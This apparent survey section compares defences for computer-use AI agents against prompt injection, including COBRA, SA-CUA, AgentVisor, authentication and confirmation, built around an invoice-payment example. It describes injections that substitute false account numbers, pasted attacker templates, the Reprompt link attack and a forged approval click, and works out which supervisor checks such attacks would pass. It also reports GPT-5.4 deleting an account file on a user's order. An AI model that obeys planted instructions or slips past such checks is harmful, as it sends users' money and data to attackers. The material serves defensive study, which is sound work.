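The result of zero successful attacks is weaker evidence for COBRA than it looks. Each group of attacks targets one of COBRA's own protections, and an attack counts as successful only if the harmful action violates the limits then in force. If a limit was too loose and allowed a harmful action, that attack might not be counted.

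Tests on other researchers' benchmarks are more informative. In one test, 14 of 19 attacks on a code-hosting site and a forum tried to misuse the site that the user's task was on. All 14 succeeded without sitemaps, and none did with them. In one of these attacks, the user wanted to comment on a reported bug, and the injection tried to add a key that would give the attacker access to the code. Both operations use the same site, so only a sitemap's description of the site's operations could distinguish them. Few sites publish sitemaps today, and Zingrillo and colleagues doubt that all sites will want to.

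COBRA has other gaps:

- **Other channels:** The proxies don't see an email program sending mail or an application writing to a file.
- **Free text:** Two comments sent to the same address look alike to COBRA even if one of them is abusive.
- **Values on the screen:** If an order form sends only product codes, COBRA can't reliably check the price.
- **Hostile tool operators:** A compromised server can do something harmful in response to a perfectly normal call.

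COBRA also makes agents less capable. On 361 desktop tasks, with up to five attempts each, Claude Sonnet 5 completed 51.0% as an ordinary agent and 38.8% when it filled both roles in COBRA. For Kimi K2.5, an open model, the rate fell from 42.1% to 25.5%.

COBRA's treatment of values shows most clearly why it can't stop a direct attack. One group of tests in STEER-Bench checks that COBRA accepts a value when it comes from the user's request and rejects the same value when it comes only from untrusted content. This rule correctly blocks a false account number that comes only from an email, but if the manager pastes a template containing the same number into the request, COBRA accepts it.

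### Checking values against a second source

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* presents SA-CUA, a system that masks the whole screen and then reveals to the planner only the parts that an outsider can't write to, such as menus, toolbars and a site's own buttons. SA-CUA finds these parts with rules based on the accessibility tree. The planner can react to what happens on the screen, but it never sees the text of an email or a forum post.

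A second model reads the masked parts. Its answers stay hidden from the planner, which can't use them in any consequential action until the system has endorsed them by checking them against a source the attacker doesn't control. If an email contains a colleague's address, for example, the system compares it with the one in the user's contact book. The expected address must come from a component that hasn't seen the email, so that the attacker can't use the email to get a false address accepted.

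In the invoice run, the agent could take the account number from the email if the number matched the company's list of suppliers. Without such a list, the system couldn't check the number, so the payment would fail unless the manager provided it.

The researchers compared SA-CUA with an unprotected agent and with CaMeL for computer use. The table shows their results in percent, with the open model Qwen3.8-27B as the planner. An attack counted as successful if it worked in at least one of three runs.

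| Measure | Unprotected agent | CaMeL for computer use | SA-CUA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success of attacks presented as a step in the task | 46.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User tasks completed during those attacks | 95.4 | 18.5 | 86.2 |
| Success of attacks that substitute a false value | 43.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| User tasks completed during those attacks | 53.4 | 18.8 | 50.9 |
| OSWorld tasks completed, with no attack | 58.3 | 8.3 | 30.6 |
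| Web tasks completed, with no attack | 90.9 | 9.1 | 50.5 |

Both isolated agents resisted every attack. SA-CUA was far more useful than the other, but it still completed only about half as many ordinary tasks as the unprotected agent. CaMeL's scores are much lower here than in its own paper, partly because this evaluation used different models and only 36 of the OSWorld tasks.

Many of the lost tasks depend on information that no independent source can confirm. If a user asks the agent to find and buy a laptop that meets some condition, the only evidence may be the seller's description. SA-CUA also sends vague requests back to the user before it starts. If a user asked it to follow the instructions on the screen, outside text would become the task, and there would be nothing to check that text against.

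On 160 hand-labelled screens, the masking rules never revealed untrusted free text, but they hid 62% to 77% of the material that was safe to show. The system also doesn't protect confidentiality, so an agent could still reveal private information in a public post.

The user's instruction is one of the sources that can endorse a value, so the manager's request could endorse an account number that an attacker had put in it. A developer could also check account numbers in the request against the supplier list, so that an unlisted number would fail wherever it appeared. The paper doesn't test this, but it seems the most promising way to extend the method to direct attacks.

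### A defence that claims to cover both routes

AgentVisor, by Ying and colleagues, adds a second trusted source: the developer's instructions. A supervising model examines every tool call that the agent proposes. It sees the system prompt, the user's request and a short structured record of earlier calls, but not the web pages and emails that the agent has read. It makes three checks, in this order:

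1. **Suitability:** Do the developer's instructions allow this tool, and does it fit the agent's role?
2. **Taint:** Does the purpose of the call follow from the user's request or from an earlier legitimate step?
3. **Integrity:** Do the details, such as the recipient, match what the user specified or what the record shows?

If a call fails, the supervisor explains which rule it broke and restates the legitimate goal. The agent then revises the call once, and the system runs the new version without a second check.

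AgentVisor worked well against both routes. With GPT-4o as the agent's model, the seven wordings of the direct attack succeeded 83% to 97% of the time without a defence, and never with AgentVisor. With AgentVisor in place, the agent still completed 74% to 93% of the users' tasks during those attacks. On the indirect route, AgentVisor cut the success rate of the most effective wording from 45.14% to 0.69%, and no other wording succeeded more than 1.69% of the time against it.

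Most of this utility comes from letting the agent try again. When the supervisor only blocked bad calls, the agent completed none of the users' tasks under direct attack, because each message mixed the user's task with the attacker's. With the correction step, it completed 85.56%. DataSentinel, a detector that rejects suspicious messages outright, had the same problem. It stopped nearly all direct attacks, but the agent never completed more than 3.25% of users' tasks.

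Ying and colleagues also removed the checks one at a time. Without the suitability check, direct attacks succeeded 38.95% of the time. Without the taint check, indirect attacks succeeded 13.33% of the time. So the defence against direct attacks depends largely on the developer's instructions, while the defence against indirect attacks depends largely on the user's request.

This limits what the direct result proves. The test used pairs of language-processing tasks. In 42 of the 49 pairs, the attacker's task was of a different kind from the user's, which a supervisor can recognize as outside the agent's role. In the other seven, both tasks were of the same kind, but no pair involved a changed detail such as the recipient of a payment. The next table applies the three checks to two attacks on the invoice run. Ying and colleagues didn't test these cases, but the outcomes follow from how they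 define the checks.

| Check | An email asks for last year's payment records | A sentence in the manager's request names a stranger's account |
|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Passes, if the agent may send email | Passes, because the agent may make payments |
| Taint | Fails, because the manager asked only for a payment | Passes, because the manager asked for a payment |
| Integrity | Not reached | Passes, because the account number is in the request |

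AgentVisor would stop the first attack because it covers direct attacks that ask for something outside the agent's job. It would probably approve the second, since it doesn't cover direct attacks that alter a detail of a permitted task. It handles only text, and Ying and colleagues leave attacks through images to future work.

The integrity check could also cause problems in a run with no attack. The manager's request doesn't contain Marlow Print's account number, and the supervisor can't read the invoice. The supervisor can check the number only if the record of earlier steps includes it, and the number in that record would have come from the email.

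### Establishing who set the task

To defend against an outsider in the task channel, a system must stop automatically trusting requests that arrive there. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) argues that every agent needs clearly defined human controllers, and that the system must be able to tell their instructions from all other input. It recommends separate identities for agents and secure input channels for users' commands. The paper doesn't measure how well these design principles work.

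The obvious first step is to authenticate whoever sets the task. A chat gateway that checks the sender would block a stranger who had found the agent's number. Díaz and colleagues add that an agent shared by several people should identify who is giving each instruction, apply that person's permissions and keep a separate memory for each person. A temp who is only allowed to look up invoices then couldn't use the agent to order a payment.

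Authentication identifies the account that sent a message, but the account's owner may not have written it. A manager who pastes a stranger's template is logged in correctly. The victims of Reprompt were also logged in correctly when a link made their browsers submit the attacker's prompt. The account check in Google's ADK repository failed in the same way.

To close this gap, the software can require the user's approval before text they didn't type enters the task channel. The agent would show the contents of a link or a pasted template in a separate box and say where they came from. Until the user approved the text, the agent would treat it as information, not instructions. Díaz and colleagues make a related recommendation that users should be able to see exactly how shared prompts and configurations might change the agent's behaviour.

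This would have interrupted Reprompt. It helps less when the text is long, because people who don't read a template before pasting it may not read it in a box either. The text a user approves can also hide the attacker's aim, as Reprompt's first prompt did by pointing to instructions on a server.

The approval step has to be secure as well. In the attack on Claude for Chrome, a rogue extension forged the click that was supposed to come from the user.

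### Limiting what a request can do

Other controls work even if the attacker has got into the task channel, because they don't depend on who wrote the request.

A model can refuse harmful requests, and it should if the manager, or someone at the manager's keyboard, tells it to forge an invoice. But this only works if the model recognises the harm. Paying £1,240 to an unfamiliar account looks like ordinary office work, so safety training gives the agent no reason to object. Refusal is unreliable even when the harm is obvious, since GPT-5.4 often deleted a system's account file when the order was in the user's message.

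Permissions set a firmer limit. The company could allow the agent to pay only approved suppliers, and never more than £5,000. If the bank enforces these limits, the agent can't pay anyone else, whether the order came from an email, a pasted template or the manager. The agent could still misuse the permissions it has, for example by overpaying Marlow Print by £180, paying the same invoice twice, or sending records through an email account it needs for its work.

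Díaz and colleagues also want permissions to change with the task, so that an agent working on a piece of creative writing, for instance, can't delete files. This defends well against planted text, but on the direct route it has the same weakness as a task-alignment check. If the system works out the agent's permissions from the request, whoever writes the request also chooses the permissions. A fixed limit set by the company avoids this problem, but it can't adapt to what the manager needs on a particular day.

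The last control is to ask the user to confirm any action that is consequential or hard to reverse. Díaz and colleagues name large deletions, significant payments and changes to security settings. Like a fixed limit, confirmation works against both routes. It is especially useful when the attacker wrote the whole request, because a question about a payment will surprise a manager who has only clicked a link.

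Asking the manager to confirm a payment works only if the manager can spot the problem. The message "Pay Marlow Print £1,240?" would look right even if the money was going to someone else. The message has to show the account number, and the manager has to compare it with a reliable record, because few people know their suppliers' account numbers by heart.

People also stop reading confirmation messages that appear too often. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* calls this confirmation fatigue and gives it as a reason for checking values automatically. Operator was much easier to attack when Liao and colleagues approved every check. A developer who asks for confirmation less often has to decide in advance which actions need it, and may leave out one that looks harmless, such as opening a web address that contains private data.

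The table sets each defence against the two routes. "Direct attack" here means an outsider's words in an honest user's request.

| Defence | What it trusts | Indirect attack | Direct attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-alignment check | The user's request | Stops actions that don't serve the request | Approves the attacker's action |
| CaMeL for computer use | The request and the plan made from it | Stops actions outside the plan, but not branch steering or false values | Writes the attacker's order into the plan |
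| COBRA | The request and approved descriptions of sites and tools | Also limits sites, operations and values, but is weaker without sitemaps | Accepts values that appear in the request |
| SA-CUA | The request, the contact book and other chosen sources | Also checks values, but can't do tasks with unverifiable ones | Can let the request endorse the attacker's value |
| AgentVisor | The developer's instructions and the request | Stopped over 98% of attacks in text-only tests | Stops jobs outside the agent's role, but probably not an altered detail |
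| Authentication | The sender's account | No effect | Stops people without access, but not text that a real user pastes or opens |
| Holding imported text for approval | The user's reading of the text | No effect | Works if the user reads and understands it |
| Refusal of harmful requests | The model's judgement of harm | Helps only if the harm is recognizable | Helps only if the harm is recognizable |
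| Fixed permissions | The company's rules | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Confirmation | The user's reading of the action | Works if the user notices the problem | Works if the user notices the problem |
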